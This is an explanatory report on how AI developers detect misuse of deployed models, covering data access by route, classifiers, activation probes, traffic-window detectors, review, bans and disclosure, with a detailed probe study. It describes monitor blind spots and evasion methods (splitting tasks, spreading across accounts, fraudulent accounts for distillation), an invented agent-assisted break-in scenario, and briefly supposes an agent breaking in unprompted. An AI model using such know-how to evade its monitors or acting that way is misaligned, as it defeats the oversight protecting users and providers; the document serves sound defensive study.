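# How AI developers monitor the use of their deployed systems for misuse, and what they disclose about it

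## What AI providers can see and what counts as misuse

Misuse monitoring is the work AI companies do to find people who use their systems to cause harm. AI providers, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run models on computers they own or rent and let people use the models through an app, a programming interface or a cloud service. Because these computers process every request, the provider can usually examine the text, images or files a user sends and the answers the model returns, at the time or later, along with the account's behaviour. If it finds misuse, it may ban the account, alert another company, call the police or tell the public.

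The public record of this work is recent. OpenAI began publishing threat reports, which describe selected misuse cases it found and stopped, in February 2024, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). In December of that year, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) described an automated system that groups large numbers of conversations so that staff see patterns instead of individual chats.

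### Misuse and its neighbours

Misuse means use that breaks the provider's rules in a way that harms or could harm others, such as having a chatbot write two hundred text messages that pretend to be from a bank. Lending a password to a flatmate may also break the rules, but it is not misuse in this sense because it harms nobody.

Some cases are borderline. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale to train their own models, a technique known as distillation. This harms Anthropic first, but the company argues that it also harms the public because the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Readers who doubt that argument will see mostly a commercial dispute.

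The same case shows that misuse may not be visible in any single message. Anthropic gives a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt seems harmless on its own, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Misuse also doesn't imply that the AI made much difference. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI system than without it. If a home cook makes a good soufflé with a chatbot's help, the uplift is how much better it is than the one they would have made from a cookbook, and it may be zero. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the malicious users OpenAI had caught were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from it. Such a claim about uplift is hard to support from a provider's records, because they contain what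 people asked and received but not what the same people would have managed without the AI.

Monitoring differs from the model's own refusals. Providers train models to decline certain requests, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, classes that training separately from detection and intervention. A refusal alone alerts nobody, and the person can rephrase the request and try again. Monitoring relies on staff and on separate programs, mainly classifiers, which sort text or behaviour into categories such as harmful and harmless, so it can catch people whose requests the model granted. The two can look alike to the user, because OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer while it runs extra checks, and if the checks fail, no text appears.

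Misuse also differs from misbehaviour by the model. A person who directs a coding agent to break into a hospital's network is misusing the agent. If the agent breaks in unprompted while fixing a bug for an honest user, the fault lies with the model, and researchers call this misalignment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can use the same methods to detect both.

### What each route reveals

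Providers see the most when people use their consumer apps directly. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the user's name, email address, phone number and payment details, along with everything the user enters and Claude returns. It also lists the type of device, the times of access and the IP address, which identifies an internet connection and gives a rough location. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the version in force since July 8, 2026 adds that the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity, and covers data from multi-step tasks and connected apps. A user can get around some of this with a false name and a borrowed bank card, but an investigator still has several details to compare across accounts.

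A programming interface, or API, lets one piece of software send requests to another. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant that uses an OpenAI model through an API. The travellers never deal with OpenAI directly, but it receives the text of each exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the labels its classifiers attached. However, the account and payment details OpenAI sees are the travel company's, and the network address usually is too.

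OpenAI needs the travel company's help to tell the travellers apart. It recommends, but does not require, that such customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, scrambled so that it contains no name or email address. The code lets OpenAI block one traveller when it might otherwise have to cut off the whole company. A blocked traveller can still return under a new account with the travel company, so OpenAI asks its customers to guard against that themselves.

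Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. It can still run a classifier on each request as it comes in, but it loses most of its ability to review old requests if it later suspects misuse, which matters for schemes spread thinly over many messages.

Zero data retention agreements have exceptions. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, and it requires 30 days of storage for some of its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it expressly authorises otherwise. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever arrangement the customer has. Providers and their business customers disagree about how much storage safety requires.

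Agentic tools, which carry out many steps by themselves, such as running code or searching databases, let the provider see more of what a user is doing, but not everything. The model runs on a server and acts by producing tool calls, which are written instructions to do things like run a command or look something up. Other software carries out each instruction and returns the result to the model, so the provider can examine both the call and the result. Whether the provider can also see what happens in between depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's API tools for running commands, editing text and operating a screen work on the customer's machine, while its web search tool runs on Anthropic's side. If Claude writes a script and the customer's computer runs it against a thousand internet addresses, Anthropic receives the script and any output that the customer's software passes back, but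 not the network traffic itself.

According to Anthropic, the data it receives from Claude Code, its coding agent, depends on where the agent runs. On a programmer's own computer, the agent sends Anthropic the prompts and the model's outputs and, by default, usage measurements that contain no code or file paths. In Anthropic's cloud, the agent works on a copy of the programmer's whole code repository, on a machine that Anthropic manages, and all outgoing network traffic passes through a checkpoint that logs it to prevent abuse. A break-in attempted from the cloud version would therefore leave a record of connections that one attempted from the local version would not. When a research agent queries an outside database through a connector, the database's owner also receives data and keeps it under its own rules.

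Many businesses rent a model from a large cloud company and never open an account with the developer. Which of the two companies can see their prompts and outputs varies by cloud service and model. Microsoft handles abuse monitoring for OpenAI models on its Foundry service, including any human review, and promises customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Anthropic processes the data for Claude on the same service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 on its Bedrock service for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what automated checks flag. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS does not share the stored text with the model's developer.

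Google, by contrast, requires customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to turn on sharing of their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic tells customers that retained data on Google's platform stays within Google's environment. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Anthropic's tools run inside Google's storage. Either way, whether Anthropic can read what a company asked Claude depends on where the company bought access.

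Resellers are even further removed, passing many customers' requests to a model through accounts they control, often without permission. Some intermediaries have permission and help the provider tell users apart. OpenRouter, which connects customers to many models, can forward a scrambled ID for each end user. If a customer supplies no IDs, all of its requests share one, and a block that one person triggers can affect all of that customer's users. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar scheme for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, in which the ID is sent with the request even when the model runs on another company's cloud.

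Illicit resellers offer no such help. In the distillation case, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran over 20,000 accounts at once, spread requests across the API and third-party clouds, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic could read the exchanges, but the account names did not show who was behind them, so it relied on IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other request metadata, and in some cases on what industry partners had seen on their own platforms. Anthropic says this evidence led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek, one of the companies involved. It described the kinds of evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

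### Models that anyone can download

On all these routes, one party runs the model for another. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot see their requests.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe use and no way to take the model back. A developer could release monitoring software with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a user can trivially disable it. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals with further training, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, although many lack the skill or motive.

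Developers of open-weight models have to rely on indirect signs of misuse. They can embed a watermark in the model's output or a fingerprint that links modified copies to the original, watch copies that other people host publicly, or infer likely abuse from what happens on comparable closed models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats these methods as only a partial substitute for direct monitoring.

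When a cloud company hosts an open-weight model for its customers, it becomes the provider and can monitor them in place of the model's developer. It may choose to monitor less closely. For example, AWS's rule of storing flagged traffic applies to OpenAI's closed models but not to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

### Why a good detector still produces false alarms

No staff could read all the text a provider can access, so classifiers sort it first. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a classifier as an algorithm that assigns a "type of harm and level of confidence" to a model's inputs and outputs. Most classifiers work on text, but activation probes are small classifiers that work on the model's internal numerical states. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes take little compute and add little delay, though developers generally have to retrain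 them for each new model.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. Anthropic found such errors in its own classifiers, which flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their CVs, because a CV is full of personal information, and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons who were discussing combat statistics.

The base rate is the share of all use that is misuse, detected or not. At an airport, it would be the share of suitcases that contain a weapon. Base rates matter because people easily mistake the false positive rate for the share of alarms that are false, and the two are very different when misuse is rare.

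In a hypothetical set of a million conversations, 100 involve misuse. A detector catches 90 of them, but it has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are correct, even though it is right about 99% of all the conversations it examines. Requiring stronger evidence for a flag would reduce the number of flags, but the detector would usually miss more real misuse. This is one reason why a flag normally leads to further checks before anyone bans an account, and why the number of flags is a very poor measure of misuse.

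### Who gets told

A provider that finds a genuine case of misuse can tell the public, other companies, governments or outside researchers. These audiences need different information.

The public mostly learns about misuse through accounts of individual cases. Nimmo and colleagues report that by October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and publicly reported over 40 networks, including scams, hacking and covert influence operations. The company chooses which cases to publish and how much detail to give. It has a practical reason to withhold some details, since describing an attack and how it was detected can help future attackers.

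Other companies can use the technical details directly. An indicator of compromise is a trace, such as a web domain, that helps defenders recognise an attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argues for sharing findings with hosting firms and software developers, whose services attackers build on, and with social media companies, where the results often appear. Rival AI developers should also receive these findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator in China who used more than one AI model, so no single provider's logs would have covered the whole operation. In the distillation case, Anthropic passed technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

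Governments have powers that companies lack, such as searching a house or making an arrest. A referral is a provider's own decision to tell the police about a user, and it may include the user's name and conversations. Providers also make other reports to authorities when they find particular kinds of material. AWS, for instance, may report apparent child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit that passes such reports on to police.

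Outside investigators who trace networks through publicly available material can use the same leads as other companies, and OpenAI names them among the people it wants to share with. Outside researchers who want to know how common misuse is need counts, definitions, and the total amount of use for comparison. Anthropic published some figures of this kind with Clio, based on a million Claude conversations, showing what people use the chatbot for. Over 10% of those conversations concerned building web and mobile applications, but Anthropic gave no comparable percentage for misuse.

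## How a flagged conversation becomes a banned account

Typically, a program flags a conversation or an account, and a person or another AI model checks the flag. The provider may then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT, focusing mainly on violence.

Cases involving organised groups go through more steps. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six for the team that handles them: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Attribution means working out who is behind the activity, which the team does only where the evidence allows. Disruption means banning the accounts. A case can end in a ban without attribution, because a provider can ban a spammer without knowing the spammer's name.

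### Signals that start a case

Hash-matching is the simplest signal. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and identical files produce identical codes. When someone uploads an image, the provider can compare its hash with those of known child sexual abuse images, and so recognise a match without anyone having to view it. OpenAI lists the method among its tools, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using it on images that users upload to the company's own products. The method works only for images that have already been catalogued.

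OpenAI also uses blocklists, which are lists of things it has already decided to reject. It does not say what is on them, but they might include web domains or email addresses.

Checking new text for misuse requires a classifier. Anthropic builds its classifiers by giving a Claude model written instructions about what to look for or by training one further for the job. Several classifiers can run on the same conversation, each covering a different type of harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model with written instructions is quick to set up but expensive to run on large amounts of text. A trained classifier takes longer to develop, but it usually costs less to run and can check an answer while the main model is still writing it.

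A classifier can change a conversation before any human knows about it. If it detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's messages. In limited cases, Anthropic can stop Claude from answering. According to *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may also apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and it removes these filters after a period with few or no violations.

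OpenAI lists reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, among its tools. The company does not explain how it uses them, though they would suit flagged conversations that a quick classifier cannot resolve.

The harmless-looking prompts in the distillation case were not unusual. Nimmo and colleagues describe a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be part of a scam or ordinary work, so OpenAI's investigators concentrate on patterns of behaviour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware that sent a fixed prompt to Google's Gemini model and ran the code that came back. The prompt would probably have seemed harmless to anyone who did not know where it came from.

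Microsoft scores a customer's traffic by how often harmful content appears in it and how severe that content is. Repeated jailbreak attempts, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, raise the score further because they suggest intent. Anthropic compares accounts with typical use and checks for oddities such as a sudden spike in activity.

Sometimes even a whole conversation doesn't reveal misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran a network of over 20 dating apps, in which Claude played about three in four of the people shown to customers. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers or charging them.

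Links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or network address, can expose these networks. According to Anthropic, operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation. They hid behind disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so it seems to come from ordinary households. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to others. The company now tries to tie suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, which it considers more effective than banning them individually.

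A link between accounts shows only that they have something in common, such as the network address that flatmates share. An account may also be used by several people, or by someone other than its owner. Anthropic found a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. In another case, hackers stole a company's API key, the password-like code that identifies a customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning that account would have cut off the company as well as the hackers.

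Some leads come from outside the provider. Anthropic uses intelligence partners and openly available sources as well as its own detection tools and enforcement team, and its staff watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. Nimmo and colleagues report that OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had asked for formal emails and help with code, and whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups two security companies had described. The chats alone would not have revealed that the email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware.

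Identity checks serve partly to detect misuse and partly to prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine platform checks. An individual needs a physical government ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

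An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can open them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. TechRadar reported that the announcement made some users fear that the company might store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it does not train its models on the data.

Identity checks matter most when there are already signs of abuse. If Anthropic detects possible resale of Claude, or use from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require verification, and it bans accounts that fail. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the company disables a suspected minor's account first and restores it if the user passes an age check. However, an identity check cannot establish what a person intends to do, and a reseller could pay someone with a valid passport to take it.

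### What the reviewer sees

At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations, looking at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. A question about how quickly a certain poison acts, for example, is more worrying after forty messages about a named ex-husband than after forty messages about the plot of a detective novel. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, pass it on for closer review or conclude that the user broke the rules. Signs of serious real-world harm lead to a deeper investigation and sometimes to a police referral.

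OpenAI says reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and must keep what they see confidential. It does not say exactly what a reviewer can open. Microsoft says reviewers for its Foundry service can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests by ID number, from secured workstations, after a team manager approves. For models that customers deploy in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must be located there.

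Often no human reads a flagged conversation. By default, Microsoft has automated systems, including AI models, check a sample of the flagged material. Employees review the material when the automated review is not confident enough or is unavailable. This is somewhat less intrusive for customers, but if the reviewing model has the same blind spot as the original classifier, it will not correct the resulting errors. The Frontier Model Forum considers human reviewers better at ambiguous cases for now, though slow and hard to scale.

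### Investigation, ban and appeal

An investigator looks more broadly than a reviewer, trying to establish what the user was doing, how, and with which other accounts. The evidence for who was responsible varies in strength. Anthropic attributed one distillation campaign to the Chinese AI company Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior employees. Nimmo and colleagues describe a less certain case, involving Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware. The language, the hours of activity and an overlap with a security company's report were all consistent with North Korean hackers, and OpenAI banned the accounts although it could not confirm the link independently.

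When OpenAI finds an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Providers also have milder options. Anthropic, for example, can issue a warning or remove a single feature. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help spammers, so it added a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

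The official reason for a ban may have little to do with what worried the investigators. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, violations of its terms of service, and account creation from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. In May 2026, it cited location when it banned several accounts whose users were doing toxin research that could serve either medicine or weapons. A location rule is much easier to apply than a judgment about a scientist's intentions, but anyone who later sorted those bans by official reason would not learn that toxins were involved.

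Users who think the provider made a mistake can appeal. A banned Claude user does this by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. In October 2026 Anthropic was warning of slow replies. Banned users can still delete their account and export at least some of their data. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation over unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. Microsoft tells owners of suspended consumer accounts to expect a result within about 14 days. OpenAI and Google also accept appeals. Each of these companies decides the appeals against its own penalties.

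Providers use finished cases to improve their detectors. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google DeepMind used its findings about state-backed hackers to strengthen both the classifiers and the Gemini model itself. Learning from past cases has a weakness, because they are the ones that existing methods could find. Outside tips partly make up for this, since they do not depend on the provider's own detectors.

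### What changes with coding agents

In a chat, a classifier can assess a question and its answer, but a coding agent may run for hours and make hundreds of tool calls while the user types only a few sentences. To monitor computer use and possible hacking, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation. A program summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find concerns about the account as a whole. This can reveal misuse whose individual steps look acceptable, but a summary may leave out a crucial command.

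Agents deserve this attention because many of the hackers Anthropic catches use them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. The sample included only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to classify, so the share among all cyber bans may differ.

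They also found that counting techniques is a poor way to spot the most dangerous attackers. The median account used 16 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. A spying campaign that received the maximum risk score of 100 used 30, but several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude Code that let the agent chain techniques and choose what to probe next without waiting for a human. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing signals for this kind of behaviour, such as long runs of autonomous steps and changes of direction that the AI chooses during a break-in.

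In this invented example, a man opens a coding agent, says he looks after the computers of a small chain of dental clinics, and asks for a security check. The agent writes a script that lists which machines answer on the network and then finds out what software they run. Administrators routinely do both, and the classifier gives these tool calls low scores. Next, the agent tries default passwords on a login page. The score rises, but professional security testers do this too, so the provider lets the session continue. One of the passwords works. The agent opens the patient database, compresses it and sends it to a rented server. That evening the man asks for the same check at a law firm, and the next morning at a hotel.

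By then the account has made about 600 tool calls. A program summarises each stretch of work in a few lines, and a second pass over the summaries reveals that the account has entered three unrelated organisations and copied their data to the same server. A reviewer searches the session for a contract or other sign of permission and instead finds a request to erase the login records. An investigator then discovers that two other active accounts paid with the same virtual card, and that a security company has listed the server as an indicator of compromise.

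Nobody works out the man's real name. The provider bans all three accounts and alerts the clinics, the law firm and the hotel. The man appeals, saying he is a security tester, but he has no letter of permission from any of them, so the ban stands. Engineers later add the sequence of password guessing, database access and bulk upload to the examples they use to train the detector.

If the three letters had been genuine, much of the same activity could have been legitimate work. Some riskier tasks are common to attackers and defenders, so Anthropic routes them through its Cyber Verification Program, a trusted access programme for security professionals. On its most capable models, it also blocks requests for activities such as mass data theft as they arrive, which might have stopped the upload.

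The man could have made detection much harder. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past classifiers by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across accounts. If he had used a separate account and card for each victim, no summary of a single account would have shown the pattern. Under zero data retention, the investigator would have had few or no earlier tool calls to review.

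### How the published processes differ

Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a gradual approach for developers. The company keeps prompts and answers from the Gemini API for 55 days to look for violations, and staff may review a project that consistently looks suspicious. Google may then email the developer to ask about the use, limit access for a while or suspend it temporarily. Permanent closure is a last resort and can extend to other Google services. For consumers, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's Google account. Misusing Gemini can therefore have wider consequences for a person than misusing a chatbot from a company that offers few other services.

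On Google Cloud, the process depends on the contract and the model. For most of its own models, Google may store a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if a classifier detects something suspicious. By default, it exempts customers who have a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms. For certain models from other developers, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google stores every prompt and response for up to 30 days, unless the developer has approved a project for zero data retention.

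Google also has special rules for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose name suggests that it refuses fewer hacking-related requests. Google may log all prompts and responses, but by default its staff do not review those of customers with a master agreement. Google probably knows these customers better than someone who signed up online, which may justify the exemption. Their employees could still misuse the model, or someone could steal one of their accounts.

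Microsoft emails a business customer when it confirms abuse. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to have Microsoft turn off storage and human review, though Microsoft warns that this may make its abuse detection less accurate. If automated checks later find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again.

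Business customers do some of the enforcement themselves. Microsoft offers them a report on which of their own users seem abusive, if they send user information with each request. Anthropic suggests that API customers screen prompts before passing them to Claude and set up their own human review. Customers have a reason to do so, because Anthropic bases its warnings on violations across an entire API account, and a few bad users could lead to a warning for the whole company.

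Meta has published detectors that others can run. The Frontier Model Forum describes Llama Guard, a classifier that sorts text into types of harm and lets developers adjust the categories, and LlamaFirewall, which combines several detection methods to protect AI agents. Outsiders can measure these tools' errors directly, but they can't learn from them how Meta treats a suspicious user of its own chatbot, because a classifier's code contains no rules about who reviews a flagged conversation or when to close an account.

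### How far to trust the descriptions

A company's description of its own process is fairly good evidence that the process exists, because the company has committed itself in public and banned users can see whether there is an appeal form. The description is poor evidence of how often the process works. OpenAI writes that it aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that warrants a ban, but a reader cannot tell how long it usually takes to find one. Anthropic admits that its safety features produce both false positives and false negatives, but gives no rates. Controlled tests can measure some error rates, but not the share of real misuse that a provider misses.

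Anthropic had built several classifiers for distillation by February 2026, but it attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to a distillation campaign by Alibaba. That is over nine times the combined total for the three campaigns it had exposed in February. Anthropic identified the operators and banned their accounts. How well the process worked depends partly on how soon the company noticed the traffic, and its description of the case gives no date for that.

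## How well misuse detectors do in controlled tests

Researchers measure a detector's errors by running it on conversations they have already labelled harmful or harmless. The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Most detectors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a high detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

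Recent tests cover three kinds of detector. Text monitors are language models that check another model's conversations. Activation probes analyze the numbers computed inside the model that is holding the conversation. Traffic-window detectors compare a large batch of requests with normal traffic.

### Text monitors

A text monitor takes the conversation itself as input, including any tool calls and their results. The simplest kind is a general-purpose model with written instructions, which needs no training labels. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) gave three models a hacking policy with 42 detailed criteria and asked them to score each passage from 0 to 100. They set the thresholds from each model's scores on harmless conversations.

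Other text monitors receive further training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about harmful and permissible content. One monitor checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pair increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

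Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the pair with a single monitor that checks each answer together with the question. Testers then found serious gaps about half as often per attempt, but the computation required rose by half. The team set the threshold so that the monitor would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Cost is the main drawback of text monitors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. Anthropic has found a cheaper method, which is to have Claude assess each conversation right after answering. Claude has already processed the conversation, so this adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling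 Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger text monitor flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% is measured against the stronger monitor's flags, so it doesn't account for harm that both monitors missed.

### Activation probes

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and these are the probe's input. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

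p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the main model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a text monitor would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

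Training a probe is difficult because a label usually applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score each token as it arrives. If a harmful exchange opens with a polite greeting, ordinary training pushes the probe to score the greeting as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by averaging scores over 16 tokens and giving most weight to the places where the probe's scores were already highest. The probe could then give a harmless opening a low score without being penalized in training.

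Probes that average over a whole prompt work badly when the prompt is long. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on hacking-related prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of them close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. A more elaborate probe, which took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3%.

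The researchers chose thresholds by weighting each type of error. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. These weights reduce false alarms for most users but allow more for security students and professionals. The elaborate probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the security questions. Both missed 8.6% of short attacks, but when harmful intent emerged over several turns, the probe missed 26% and the text monitor 14%. Google has since put probes based on this work into use with Gemini.

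A provider can run a probe as a step in generating the reply, where it can stop the reply before the next token, or in parallel, where it adds no delay but may react too late. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that supports both.

### Traffic-window detectors

Judging each conversation alone misses harm that is spread over several. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic is trying to detect such harm for customers whose data it does not store. A traffic-window detector examines many requests together. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) built one to catch people who copy a model by collecting its answers, as in the distillation campaigns against Anthropic.

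Its input is a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many. A compact language model converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that queries about similar things get similar lists. The detector then compares the window with a window of harmless traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within window A + average similarity within window B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

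If both windows contain the same mix of queries, the terms roughly cancel. If one contains hundreds of variations on a few medical questions, its queries resemble each other more than they resemble normal traffic, and the result is positive.

The method needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared harmless windows with each other 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the results fell below. They measured a false positive rate of 0.3%, lower than the roughly 5% this threshold would suggest. This is probably because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 comparisons, and an average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

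The detector caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5% (75 of 1,500 queries). An older method, based on Mahalanobis distance, caught 70.5% at the 5% share but also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows.

Comparing two windows takes a few million similarity calculations, which should require far less computation than having a large model read 1,500 queries. However, a flag applies to the whole window, so an investigator still has to work out which accounts are responsible. The "normal" traffic in these tests was also fairly uniform, with material such as film reviews, news articles and quiz questions from public datasets. A real provider's traffic is much more varied, and an honest new customer with an unusual project could look like an attacker.

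### The Iris Cyber Probe study

The most detailed recent comparison of a probe with text monitors is the November 2026 study by Alfano and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI. Their Iris Cyber Probe runs on Beam, the company's model. At each token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer, compresses them to 64 numbers and updates a running memory, so its score also reflects earlier tokens. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

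The training data consisted of 52,387 traces, full records of agent sessions that include requests, reasoning, tool calls and results. Some came from real deployment, some came from vendors, and an automated attacker generated the rest. A language model divided the traces into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and judged each chunk by answering a fixed series of policy questions. A chunk stayed unlabelled if the model's uncertainty left more than one verdict possible. This produced just over a million labelled chunks.

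The researchers then set thresholds so that each detector would flag at most 5% of the harmless traces in a validation set separate from the training and test data. A trace counted as flagged if any of its chunks was flagged. On the test set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, the best of the three text monitors, detected 72.7%.

The gap almost disappears when monitors are scored on whole traces. The probe flagged 94.1% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%, because a harmful trace contains about nine harmful chunks on average and a monitor only has to catch one. The two are about equally good for a provider that wants to find suspicious accounts and review them later. The probe is better at locating the harm within a trace, which matters if the provider wants to interrupt it. But the probe's first flag came after the first harmful chunk in 795 of the 2,828 harmful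 traces, and another 168 traces got no flag.

The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on a million labels from the same judge that labelled the test set. The text monitors had only the written policy and one attempt at each chunk. All three text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates on a separate set of short, isolated requests. The judge's labels are also not entirely reliable. When the researchers checked chunks from harmful traces that the judge had labelled harmless but the probe had flagged, many seemed harmful.

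The study found that the probe reduced throughput, the amount of text the system produces in a given time, by 0.6%. The researchers measured this with 64 simultaneous users, Beam running on four graphics processors, and the probe on a fifth. Running the probe on one of the four instead removed the need for extra hardware, but throughput fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

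### Flagging harm in time

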